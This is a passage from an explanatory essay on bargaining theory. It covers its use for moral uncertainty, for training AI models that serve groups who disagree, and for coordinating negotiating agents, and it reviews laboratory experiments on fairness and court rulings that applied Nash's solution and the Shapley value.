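A person may be unsure which moral theory is correct, and a designer may be unsure which one an AI system should follow. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as parties to a bargain. They use the weighted Nash solution, weighting each theory by the person's *credence* in it, which is the probability the person assigns to its being true. Splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't give it more influence, because the copies share its credence.

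The best-known alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means multiplying the value each theory assigns to an action by the credence in that theory, then adding the results. Unlike Nash's solution, this method requires a single scale for theories that may have very little in common.

Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so the disagreement point has to be set by convention. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result for each theory, a fixed action such as doing nothing, and a *random dictator*. A random dictator picks a theory by lottery, with chances equal to the credences, and takes the option that theory ranks highest. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and there are two options, each giving a different theory 1 and the other 0. The random dictator then gives each theory an expected 0.5. If a third option gives both theories 0.7, choosing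 it gains each of them 0.2. Without that option, nothing is better than the lottery for both theories, and the bargaining rule recommends tossing a coin.

The result also depends on which decisions are included in the same bargain. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. The utilitarian value comes first in each cell.

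| | Reduce extinction risk | Support homeless people |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one person | 10, −10 | −9, −9 |
| Let two people die | 9, 9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, Nash's solution is a coin toss for each, with an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one bargain, the solution is to let the two people die and fund work on extinction risk. This has a value of 9 under both theories, because the option each theory favors is chosen in the decision that matters most under that theory.

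Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem, because nobody can bargain over a lifetime of decisions at once, and any smaller set of decisions looks arbitrary. The problem would be worse for a shared AI system that makes millions of decisions. But fixed weights avoid it when the decisions are independent. With equal weights and the values in the table, Jenny would reach the same good compromise by taking the decisions one at a time. Killing one person would gain 1 on the utilitarian theory and lose 19 on the common-sense theory, so she would reject it without considering the money. The parties to a shared system could therefore bargain once over a broad policy, derive weights from the result, and have the system apply them case by case.

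Nash's solution also treats some lotteries as compromises. If one theory favours giving to the poor, another favours helping animals, and both value money linearly, it ranks splitting a donation in half and tossing a coin for all of it equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin toss.

Bargaining offers some protection against moral theories on which the stakes are enormous. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even a tiny credence that they can suffer might dominate a calculation of expected choiceworthiness. Under Nash's solution, multiplying all of a theory's values by a billion does not increase its influence. The protection is incomplete, because a disagreement point that is bad for a high-credence theory can still lead to an outcome that favours a low-credence one.

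In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. In the version published in 2024, they no longer thought that either approach was clearly better, according to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), who quote the later verdict in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*.

### A marketplace of theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with a different disagreement point. They treat each theory as an agent that controls a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and that can spend this share as it likes or trade with the others. Someone torn between charities for deworming and soup kitchens would therefore split the donation in proportion to their credence in the theories favouring each, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness would usually send everything to one charity.

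Trade between the theories matters when acting on each one separately would cancel out. Suppose Jane is torn between a theory that favors more people existing and one that favors fewer. If she allocates half of her savings to each, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the combined result is worthless under both theories. Malaria nets have some value under both, so Nash's solution is to spend all the money on nets.

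Many choices cannot be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it, and the theories can make deals before the draw. Without a deal, a person with 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer an alternative in which the person does whatever the lottery would most probably have selected.

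Their answer to Jenny's problem is that she should bargain over all the plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide about both the killing and the donation, so she should bargain over them together. This is reasonable for people, but it has an odd implication for AI. A more capable system can decide on larger plans, so two systems with the same moral credences might act differently only because one can plan further ahead.

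The marketplace seems most useful for a shared system whose work can be divided. L and P could each own a share of its computing time, use it for their own research and trade hours when both would benefit. The marketplace would not help with decisions that the system can make only once, such as whether to release a dangerous discovery.

### Training one model for several groups

Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings must decide what to do when raters disagree. The formal bargaining rules can serve directly as training objectives. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, rate a chatbot's answers. A approves of 60% of the current model's answers and B approves of 40%. Training for A alone would raise A's approval to 90% and leave B's unchanged, while training for B alone would raise B's to 50% and leave A's unchanged. The developers can also reach any mixture of these two results.

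| What training maximises | Group A's approval | Group B's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 90% | 40% |
| The product of the gains (Nash) | 75% | 45% |
| The smallest fraction of a group's possible gain (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 75% | 45% |
| The smallest gain (egalitarian) | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| The worst-off group's approval | 60% | 50% |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same result here because the trade-off between the groups is constant. The last objective gives A no benefit because B's approval never reaches A's starting level.

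Han and colleagues show that several existing methods for training predictive models correspond to bargaining solutions, even though their designers did not present them that way. For example, one widely used method minimises the error for the worst-served group, which matches the solution in the last row of the table.

The choice between absolute and proportional gains often matters in real data. Han and colleagues examined 400 cases in which a model predicts income for two groups. The cases differed in the US state, the personal characteristics used, and whether the groups were divided by sex or race. The two groups had roughly similar room for improvement in only 27% of cases. In another 26%, one group could improve more than twice as much as the other.

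Han and colleagues recommend the Kalai-Smorodinsky objective when groups differ greatly in this way. It never leaves a group worse off than under the baseline model, provided that the new model could have reproduced the baseline. Nash's objective can make predictions worse for one of the groups after a switch to a more flexible model. But they do not think one objective is best for every application, and suggest that developers first decide which axioms matter for theirs.

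The Kalai-Smorodinsky objective also has the practical weakness that developers have to estimate each group's best possible result from limited data. The guaranteed accuracy improves with the square root of the number of examples but gets worse when some group has very little room for improvement. The proofs also rely on conditions that may fail for very large models. Han and colleagues suggest extending the approach to evaluating language models, but their experiments use simple linear models.

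### AI systems that simulate a bargain

Each time it faces a new situation, a system could also work out what the affected people would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all accept under fair conditions. It uses Nash's product of gains as one way to define the ideal agreement. Finding that agreement may take too much time and computation, so the system chooses among approximations that take less. It might follow an existing rule, work out what would happen if everyone acted a certain way, or simulate a negotiation between the people involved. When the stakes are high enough, it might ask real people to negotiate.

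In the formal version, the system picks the method with the highest expected product of gains minus the cost of using that method. This subtraction makes the choice depend on the scale of each person's utilities, a problem that Nash's solution avoids. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, the product grows tenfold but the cost stays the same, so the system may switch to a method with a higher cost although nobody's preferences have changed. The designers would need a common scale for utility and cost.

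Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving language models different instructions, without any new training. The main test had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file when its owner cannot be reached. Following the usual rule served everyone's interests in the 120 easy cases, but in the 120 hard cases, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protects.

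- Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases, but made many mistakes on the hard ones.
- Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right, but used the most computation.
- Models told to choose between these methods usually followed rules in the easy cases and more often simulated a negotiation in the hard ones. They were accurate in most cases and used a moderate amount of computation.

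The third instruction helped the smallest model most. These results show that language models can follow a contractualist method when asked, but they are weaker evidence that the method is right. Levine and colleagues themselves labelled as correct the agreement that a simulated negotiation should reach, so the test favoured models that simulated one. The hard cases also had a solution that benefited everyone, but L and P would need a system that could choose between several efficient agreements when each state prefers a different one.

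### Britain's call for bargaining solutions

The British government has paid for research on this problem through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In October 2024, the agency invited proposals on the social side of a £59 million programme to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. One of its suggested topics was "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals, preferences and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. Researchers might, for instance, combine several parties' safety requirements into one score, or find an efficient policy that implements a chosen bargaining solution without too much computation.

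The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists six teams that ARIA funded. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads the most relevant project, which is about combining people's safety preferences. Its title describes the work as a social choice approach. Social choice is a field that includes voting theory and often works without a disagreement point. The other teams study AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, private ways to verify safety, and public deliberation about what AI systems should do. None of the six titles mentions bargaining.

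Under the call's timetable, the projects would have begun in March 2025 and ended by about September 2026. ARIA's page reports no results from them.

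## What people judge fair, and what utilities leave out

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions ignore the units in which each party measures its gains, but people bargaining in laboratories usually take them into account. If both sides can see how much money each will make, their agreements move towards equal amounts, and sometimes reach them exactly.

### Dividing money in the laboratory

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) gave 30 pairs of male students one of three tasks, with ten pairs per task. The students sat face to face and got money from the task only if they agreed on a division.

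| Task | Nash's solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 | 50¢ each | 50¢ each | 50¢ each |
| Divide $1, with one student limited to 60¢ | 50¢ each | 37.5¢ to the limited student, 62.5¢ to the other | 50¢ each |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2¢ each to one student and 1¢ to the other | 60¢ and 30¢ | 60¢ and 30¢ | 40¢ each |

The result of the third task contradicts scale invariance, which requires an equal split of the chips. Nydegger and Owen took the result of the second task as support for independence of irrelevant alternatives. But a pair that wanted equal money would also have ignored the 60-cent limit, and the third task suggests that the students did want equal money.

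A defender of Nash could reply that money is not utility, and that nobody measured the students' attitudes to risk. Roth and Malouf (1979) met this objection in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* by having students bargain over lottery tickets. Each student could win only their own prize, and holding 40% of the tickets gave a 40% chance of winning it. If we set the utility of the prize at 1 and of no prize at 0, a 40% chance is worth 0.4 to any student, whatever the prize and however cautious the student. Changing a prize therefore only changes the units of utility, so Nash's solution always divides the tickets equally.

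In some pairs both students knew both prizes, while in others each knew only their own. The table shows the first-listed student's average lead in tickets, in percentage points. The figures come from *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982).

| Prizes | Limit on the second student's tickets | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
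| $1 and $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the prizes were unequal, the student with the smaller prize needed a 50-point lead in tickets for both students to have the same expected winnings. When there was no limit, students who knew both prizes agreed to a lead more than half that size. Those who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally, as Nash's solution predicts.

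That second group might have been equalising the only thing both players could see, rather than following Nash's solution. Roth and Malouf tested this in 1982 with 46 pairs of students who divided chips over computer terminals. In two of the four games, each extra chip for one student meant two fewer for the other, and both students knew it. Scale invariance then requires a division of 75 chips to 37.5. Students who didn't know what the other's chips were worth mostly chose 50 each, so the average lead of one student over the other was never more than about 7 chips.

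So in an AI agreement, if L and P can both see the project's revenue but only L knows its own profit, they may well agree to split the revenue equally. P has reason to ask for L's accounts if it suspects that L keeps more of each unit of revenue as profit than P does.

In another game, one student could get at most 60% of the tickets and the other at most 30%, and both could have their maximum at once. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60% and 30%. Only one chose 30% each, the division a strictly egalitarian rule would require, which wasted half of the first student's possible chance. People seem willing to accept an unequal division when the alternative is to throw something away.

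More recent evidence also favours equal gains over Nash's solution. In *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025) had buyers and sellers negotiate how much of a good the seller would make and how much the buyer would pay. When buyers had plenty of money, the results implied equal bargaining power. Duffy and colleagues then limited the buyers' money, because Nash's solution and Kalai's proportional solution make different predictions in that case.

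In an invented example, *q* units cost the seller *q* dollars to make and are worth 20√*q* dollars to the buyer, who has only $112. Under Nash's solution, the buyer spends all $112 on about 68 units and gains $53, while the seller gains $44. Under the proportional solution with equal bargaining power, also called the egalitarian solution, the seller makes only 64 units and each side gains $48. The experiment by Duffy and colleagues strongly supported Kalai's proportional solution. Steinerberger cites it as evidence for something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky, but that is a different rule from the one the experiment tested.

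### How much fallbacks matter to people

The bargaining rules also give a lot of weight to what each party gets without a deal, more than people do in laboratory experiments. For *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) recruited 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens between two farms. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how heavily they were taxed and how many hens they would get without an agreement. Each participant could check both farms' earnings for any division.

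Across 12 such situations, the most common agreement gave both people equal money. In five of them, an equal division left one person worse off than no deal, yet a significant number of pairs still chose it. They rarely did so when it would have cost that person 62% or more of their fallback, and in the others of these five the cost was at most 44%.

On average, agreements came closest to a rule called *deal-me-out*. It divides the money equally unless one party could get more than half on its own. Then that party gets its fallback and the other gets the rest. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly. If L and P both valued money linearly, deal-me-out would divide it very differently from those two solutions.

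| L's fallback, in units | Deal-me-out | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 40 | 50–50 | 70–30 |
| 60 | 60–40 | 80–20 |

Under deal-me-out, a modest fallback does not affect the negotiated split, so L would gain little from building a small version of the project as leverage.

These experiments are better evidence about what people find fair than about what states will sign. Participants in Paris earned about 11 euros from bargaining, and someone may give up a euro or two for equality more readily than a government would give up billions. But voters and legislatures have to approve many agreements, and they too may judge a deal by comparing the money each side can be seen to get.

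### Needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people which division was just when they had nothing to gain themselves. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, who found a single question at the end of their entrance examination. Jones and Smith are to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados and cannot trade afterwards. The question came in three versions:

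- **Needs.** Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both men care only about the vitamin.
- **Tastes.** Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.
- **Beliefs.** Nobody knows how much vitamin the fruits contain. Jones believes that a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none, while Smith believes that each has 50.

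In all three versions, Jones's utility is 100 for each grapefruit, and Smith's is 50 for each fruit. Any rule that uses only these utilities must therefore give the same division every time, but the respondents recommended different divisions in different versions.

| Division | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 8% | 9% | 34% |
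| 6 grapefruit to Jones, everything else to Smith | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit to Jones, everything else to Smith | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit to Jones, everything else to Smith | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit to Jones, everything else to Smith | 2% | 35% | 7% |

If the men would get nothing without a deal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give Jones eight grapefruit, so that each man has 800 units of utility. Nash's solution and the utilitarian solution give Jones all 12, so that he has 1,200 units and Smith has 600. Respondents overwhelmingly rejected the second division when the fruit met a need, but chose it more often than any other when the fruit only satisfied a taste.

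Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20, so in the needs version Smith has to eat more fruit to get the same amount of vitamin. Again 82% of respondents equalised the vitamin, this time by giving Jones only four grapefruit. The change doesn't affect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, because it only rescales Smith's utility. In the tastes version, where Smith would now pay only 20 cents a pound, just 6% compensated Smith by giving Jones four grapefruit, and 47% gave Jones all of them.

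Many people also thought it fair to give more to someone who gets less health from the same resources, but only up to a point. When Smith's body could extract only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, giving both people equal vitamin meant leaving Jones with two grapefruit, and support for that division fell to 38%. A fixed egalitarian formula would equalize the vitamin no matter how much Jones had to give up.

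The beliefs version bears on Critch and Russell's cake example, in which a shared robot judges how well it serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs. A third of respondents disregarded Jones's and Smith's beliefs and divided both fruits equally, although both men would have preferred other divisions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel removed this complication in a question about an estate worth $1,000. One brother is sure it is worth $1,200, and the other is sure it is worth $800. Neither will learn what the other receives. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each brother $500. The rest gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would believe he had half.

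In a final variation, the men still differed in their needs and the payoff set was the same, but grapefruit now supplied one vitamin and avocados another. Jones needed the first vitamin, but his body used up half a milligram of the second for every milligram of the first. Smith needed only the second. Of 110 respondents, 37% chose equal utilities of 800, compared with 82% in the original needs question, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. One possible reason is that the 1,200 and 600 division now gave Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith had no use for, and half the avocados. Splitting the only contested fruit equally may have seemed fair regardless of the resulting utilities.

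The questions were hypothetical and offered a short list of answers, and the examination setting may have encouraged people to look for a correct solution. But groups of economists in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the original needs question, so inexperience and the examination setting do not seem to explain the pattern.

### The objection from missing information

The standard bargaining solutions are *welfarist*, Amartya Sen's term for views that judge outcomes only by utilities. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen objected to treating such solutions as ethical recommendations. Unemployed workers may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a contract, but their agreement doesn't make the wages good.

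John Roemer developed the objection in *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986). A bargaining rule uses only a payoff set and a disagreement point, so it has to treat any two situations with the same numbers alike, regardless of whether the parties are dividing medicine or luxury goods, who produced them, or who owned them before. Roemer argues that the axioms look modest as conditions on numbers but are very strong as conditions on justice, because they link the answers to situations that may have nothing in common except their numbers.

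Besides needs, tastes and beliefs, Yaari and Bar-Hillel list endowments, effort or contribution, and rights or legitimate claims as possible grounds for departing from an equal division. Several of these matter for AI. Suppose that in one case L built the joint project's system entirely from its own research, and in another L trained it on medical records copied from P without permission. If P's consent is necessary only because P makes the component, the payoff set and the disagreement point could be identical in both cases. A rule that uses only utilities would then have to give P the same 33.3 or 38.2 units in each.

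One reply is to put the missing facts into the model before applying a rule. An arbitrator could give P a better disagreement point because L took P's data, give more weight to the needier party, or measure both states' gains in years of healthy life. This is workable and is probably how anyone would use a bargaining solution in practice. But the arbitrator then needs a separate theory of needs and rights to choose those inputs, which may affect the division more than the formula does.

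*Natural Justice* (Binmore, 2005) offers a more ambitious reply. It argues that most social situations have many possible stable agreements, and that fairness norms evolved as a way to choose one, because groups that could settle quickly did better than groups that fought over the choice. Binmore models these norms as the bargain people would reach if they imagined that they might occupy either party's position. When no outside power can enforce the result, this bargain is a form of the egalitarian solution.

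This solution requires a comparison of people's gains. That comparison comes from the group's shared culture, so it can take account of need, effort and social standing. Binmore can therefore agree with Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents that the same bundle of fruit should be divided differently in different settings. This is consistent with Binmore's view that Nash's solution has no ethical merit, because the ethical content is in the comparison of gains.

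Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people learn what is fair from what works. In *Focal points and bargaining* (1993), researchers trained different groups of subjects to use four different bargaining solutions, then let them play the same game for a long time. Binmore, one of the researchers, later reported that groups settled on different outcomes and that their members tended to call their own group's outcome fair.

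The experiment also shows the weakness of the reply, because if people come to regard almost any stable outcome as fair, their agreement is evidence of how a society coordinates, but not of whether the division is just. A norm could have become stable because one side was always stronger. Binmore's account also relies on a shared culture to compare the parties' gains, and the countries and firms that might divide AI's gains have little shared experience of dividing anything similar.

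### Starting from claims

Another approach begins with what each party is entitled to ask for. Suppose a fund has 100 units. One claimant has a valid claim to 100, perhaps for lost income, and another has a valid claim to 50. Three well-known rules divide the fund differently:

- The *proportional rule* gives each claimant the same fraction of its claim, so they get 66.7 and 33.3.
- The *equal-awards rule* gives both the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. Each gets 50.
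- The *contested-garment rule* comes from a case in the Talmud in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. The second claimant concedes half of the fund to the first, who concedes nothing. They split the contested half equally and end up with 75 and 25.

The next table shows how the rules diverge as the fund changes size.

| Units in the fund | Proportional | Equal awards | Contested garment |
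|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.7, 13.3 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 100 | 66.7, 33.3 | 50, 50 | 75, 25 |
| 130 | 86.7, 43.3 | 80, 50 | 90, 40 |

If both claimants value money linearly, each of these divisions of the 100 units is also a bargaining solution to a problem defined by the claims. If neither claimant can receive more than their claim and both get nothing without a deal, Nash's solution is equal awards and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the proportional division. If the disagreement point instead gives each claimant what the other concedes, here 50 and 0, Nash's solution is 75 and 25. Bargaining theory can therefore accommodate rights, provided that someone has already decided which claims are valid and how they should enter the problem.

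Claims rules make that decision visible, which helps when a fund compensates identifiable losses. The incentive to exaggerate a claim differs between rules. If the second claimant raised its claim from 50 to 100, its award would rise to 50 units under either the proportional or the contested-garment rule. Under equal awards it already had 50, so it would gain nothing.

All three rules are meant for shortages. If the fund grew to 200 units, both claims could be paid in full, and the rules would not cover how to divide the remaining 50. AI could well produce far more than people's total prior losses. A claims rule might then be used to settle compensation first, with the rest divided by some other principle.

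### Bargaining over the rule

L and P may agree that a formal rule should decide but disagree about which one. In the original 100-unit project, L would favour Nash's solution, which gives it 66.7 units, over the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives it 61.8. P would favour the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Eric van Damme studied this problem in 1986. In his procedure, each party names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions conflict, the parties rule out any outcome that gives a party more than its own solution would. They then apply both solutions to the remaining outcomes, and repeat.

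1. L names Nash's solution and P names Kalai-Smorodinsky. The parties rule out anything above 66.7 units for L or 38.2 for P.
2. Nash's solution stays at 66.7 units for L. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from 61.8 to 64.4, because P's maximum has fallen further than L's.
3. After another round, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives L 65.6 units. It keeps moving until both solutions give L 66.7.

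Van Damme showed that the parties end up at Nash's solution if they may name only rules that meet certain conditions, including scale invariance. They end up there because his solution doesn't change when they remove options, which has little to do with fairness. If L could name the utilitarian solution and P named Kalai-Smorodinsky, P's solution would shift in the same way until L had 75 units. If L named the utilitarian solution and P named Nash's, neither solution would change and the procedure would never produce an agreement.

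Under a different procedure, each party first secures what the other's preferred rule would give it, which is 61.8 units for L and 33.3 for P. The two then apply their rules to the remaining 4.9 units, and both rules give L about 64.3 units in total. L would prefer van Damme's procedure and P would prefer this one, so they could disagree about the procedure just as they disagreed about the rule.

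The stakes in this example are small, and two sensible governments would probably split the difference, but software that negotiates without supervision may not be able to. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) trained learning agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies deployed negotiating systems without consulting each other.

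In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing when they choose differently. Both gain from matching, but one option has the larger total payoff and the other is more equal. Neither agent can profit by cheating, yet agents trained to pursue different ideas of the common good cooperated much less successfully than agents trained together. Separately trained agents with the same idea of the common good did only slightly worse than those trained together.

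In a second game, agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins required both agents to act together but benefited one of them more. An agent that cared about inequality therefore let the disadvantaged agent take some other coins alone. A partner trained to maximise the total sometimes treated this as cheating and punished it. The two agents then came into conflict even though each was trying to follow an impartial principle.

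Stastny and colleagues improved the results with *norm-adaptive* agents, each with a list of principles it is willing to follow. If its partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. In the simple game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common.

However, a flexible side can end up with less. Suppose L's system accepts either Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, while P's accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky. They agree on P's rule, and L gets 61.8 units instead of 66.7. L could have insisted on Nash, but if both systems were inflexible, both sides would get nothing. Each side therefore wants the other to be flexible, as in the game of chicken.

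The agents in these experiments also knew each other's rewards exactly and chose from a short list of principles the researchers had written. Rival developers would probably have to agree in advance on at least one principle that all their systems will accept, and on how a system can tell an unfamiliar principle from a breach of the agreement.

### Learning to bargain from people

Developers could avoid choosing a principle by training AI systems on records of human negotiations. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026), such systems also learn people's mistakes. Human negotiators fix on the first offer or accept an early deal when another would be better for both sides. A model that imitates them faithfully will propose similarly wasteful deals.

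Singh and colleagues built a model that proposes a payoff for each party. In its last steps, a correction pushes the payoffs towards a larger product of the parties' gains and penalises leaving any party below its fallback. In their tests, every proposal gave each party at least its fallback. The model reached 99% of the efficiency of Nash's solution on artificial problems, but only 89% and 54% on two collections of real negotiations. This was still 20 to 60 percentage points better than models without the correction.

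Removing waste is a clear improvement because both parties can gain. Choosing among the efficient outcomes is a separate decision, and the laboratory evidence suggests that many users would object to Nash's solution if they could see how much money each side was making. Developers could design a similar correction to produce equal gains or follow a claims rule, but they could not use the records of past negotiations to decide which to choose.

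## Bargaining formulas in courts and international agreements

Courts, regulators and governments have considered similar formulas with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, far more than students in a laboratory lose by ignoring one. They have accepted a few of these formulas.

### Patent damages

When an American court finds that a company has infringed a patent, it can set damages by asking what royalty the two sides would have agreed on in a hypothetical negotiation. The patent makes some extra profit possible, and the royalty divides that profit between them.

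Expert witnesses long used the *25% rule* as a starting point for estimating patent damages. Under this rule, the company using the patent pays about a quarter of its expected profit on the product (Morgan Lewis, *The Federal Circuit’s Decision in Uniloc*, 2011). The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, upheld a verdict based on the rule as late as March 2010 (Shield and Whittle, *Federal Circuit Breaks the 25 Percent Rule of Thumb*, 2011). Ten months later, in *Uniloc v. Microsoft*, the same court called it "a fundamentally flawed tool" and barred evidence that relied on it. The court acknowledged that it had "passively tolerated" the rule because no party had squarely challenged it (quoted in 271 Patent Blog, *CAFC Nixes 25% "Rule of Thumb" Application For Estimating Patent Damages*, 2011). Lower courts had allowed it largely because it was widely accepted.

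The court objected that the rule did not account for the facts of each case. In its example, reported by Mondaq, the rule gives the same royalty rate for a portfolio of basic hard-drive patents as for one patent on a small improvement in film emulsion.

Nash's solution met the same objection in *VirnetX v. Cisco*. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Virnetx, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Prost, 2014), a jury had awarded $368.16 million against Apple for infringing four patents. VirnetX's expert had applied Nash's solution in two ways, both starting from an equal split. According to the National Law Review, the first calculation came to $588 million. The second assumed that 18% of sales of Apple's iOS devices depended on FaceTime, its video-calling feature, and gave VirnetX 45% of the resulting profit, or $606 million.

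The Federal Circuit rejected both calculations in September 2014. In a passage quoted in the law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* (2014), the court said that an expert who relies on Nash's theorem must first establish that its premises fit the case. The court also worried that jurors would hesitate to move far from 50–50 even if the evidence supported a radically different split. The patent blog IPBiz (2014) quotes this passage and a Reuters report that VirnetX's shares fell by as much as 59.8%. The ruling does not forbid using Nash's solution, but trial judges may now demand more evidence, according to Law360's *A Guide To Understanding Fed. Circ.'s VirnetX Opinion* (2014).

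Bargaining theory supports the court here, because an expert who starts by halving the profit leaves out the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal. Suppose a patented feature adds $100 million to a company's profit, but the company could design around the patent for $20 million. Without a licence, the company would still keep $80 million and the patent holder would earn nothing, so a deal saves only $20 million. If both sides value money linearly, Nash's solution splits that saving equally and gives the patent holder $10 million, which is 10% of the added profit.

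### A merger and the cost of a blackout

In *United States v. AT&T*, the government used Nash's solution to forecast prices. AT&T, which owned the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, wanted to buy Time Warner in a $108 billion transaction. Time Warner's Turner Broadcasting licensed channels such as CNN to DirecTV and its rivals. If Turner and a distributor could not agree on a fee, the distributor would stop carrying the channels and lose subscribers, while Turner would lose fees and advertising revenue.

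After the merger, a blackout would cost Turner's owner less, because some of those subscribers would switch to DirecTV. Nash's solution then predicts higher fees for rival distributors. The government's expert, Carl Shapiro, estimated the increase at $587 million a year. After allowing for savings at AT&T, his model predicted a net cost to consumers of $286 million for 2016.

The trial judge accepted that the theory could apply to these negotiations but did not believe the forecast, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc* (2019). AT&T's expert had studied earlier cases in which programmers and distributors merged or separated, and found no statistically significant effect on prices. Shapiro had taken the expected loss of subscribers from a consultant's report without knowing that the figure had later changed. Turner had also offered about 1,000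 distributors a seven-year right to arbitration, with no blackout while a case was pending. Shapiro conceded that including this offer would require "a completely different model".

The judge also relied on a comparison by Time Warner's chief executive, who likened a blackout before the merger to a 1,000-pound weight falling on Turner, and one afterwards to a 950-pound weight. The judge reasoned that such a small difference would not change how Turner negotiated. This contradicts Nash's solution, under which, if both sides value money linearly, cutting one side's loss from a breakdown by 50 moves the price 25 in its favour, however large the remaining loss. The appeal court conceded that some of the judge's remarks, taken alone, seemed to address whether a blackout would happen rather than what it would cost. But the judge's view has some laboratory support. Small changes in a weak fallback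 also make no difference under the deal-me-out rule, which predicted agreements better than Nash's solution.

Companies' opinions of Nash's bargaining theory seem to depend on which side they are on. In 2010, when Comcast wanted to buy NBC Universal, DirecTV told the Federal Communications Commission that Nash's model, which it called "a standard economic model", predicted significantly higher prices for other distributors. By 2018 DirecTV belonged to AT&T, and the defendants dismissed the theory as "preposterous" and "absurd".

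The Comcast merger went ahead in 2011 under conditions that included *baseball arbitration*, in which each side makes a final offer and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Distributors would keep the channels until the arbitrator decided. Turner copied this arrangement in a later merger. In both mergers, the companies accepted a change to the disagreement point instead of a formula for the price. A supplier of chips or AI models could similarly commit to keep supplying a customer on the old terms until an arbitrator decides on new ones.

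### Songwriters and streaming services

The Copyright Royalty Board has been more receptive to the Shapley value, which pays each party its average marginal contribution. This panel of three judges sets some of the royalties that American companies pay for copyrighted work. In 2015 it had to divide a remaining $1 million of cable television royalties between two claimants. According to a critical article from the Cato Institute, the board called the Shapley value the "optimal" measure of relative value, although neither side had proposed it. Economists soon began submitting their own Shapley calculations.

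The Board relied mainly on such calculations when it set the royalties that streaming services would pay songwriters and music publishers from 2018 to 2022. The D.C. Circuit (2020) describes how it reached a rate:

1. It took the highest total royalty, as a share of revenue, in the model of Spotify's expert, Leslie Marx. The Board treated this as a minimum because it thought Marx had overstated the services' costs and understated their revenue.
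2. It took the lowest total from Richard Watt, an expert for the copyright owners, as a maximum. Watt's figures had come in rebuttal, so Marx had not been able to answer them.
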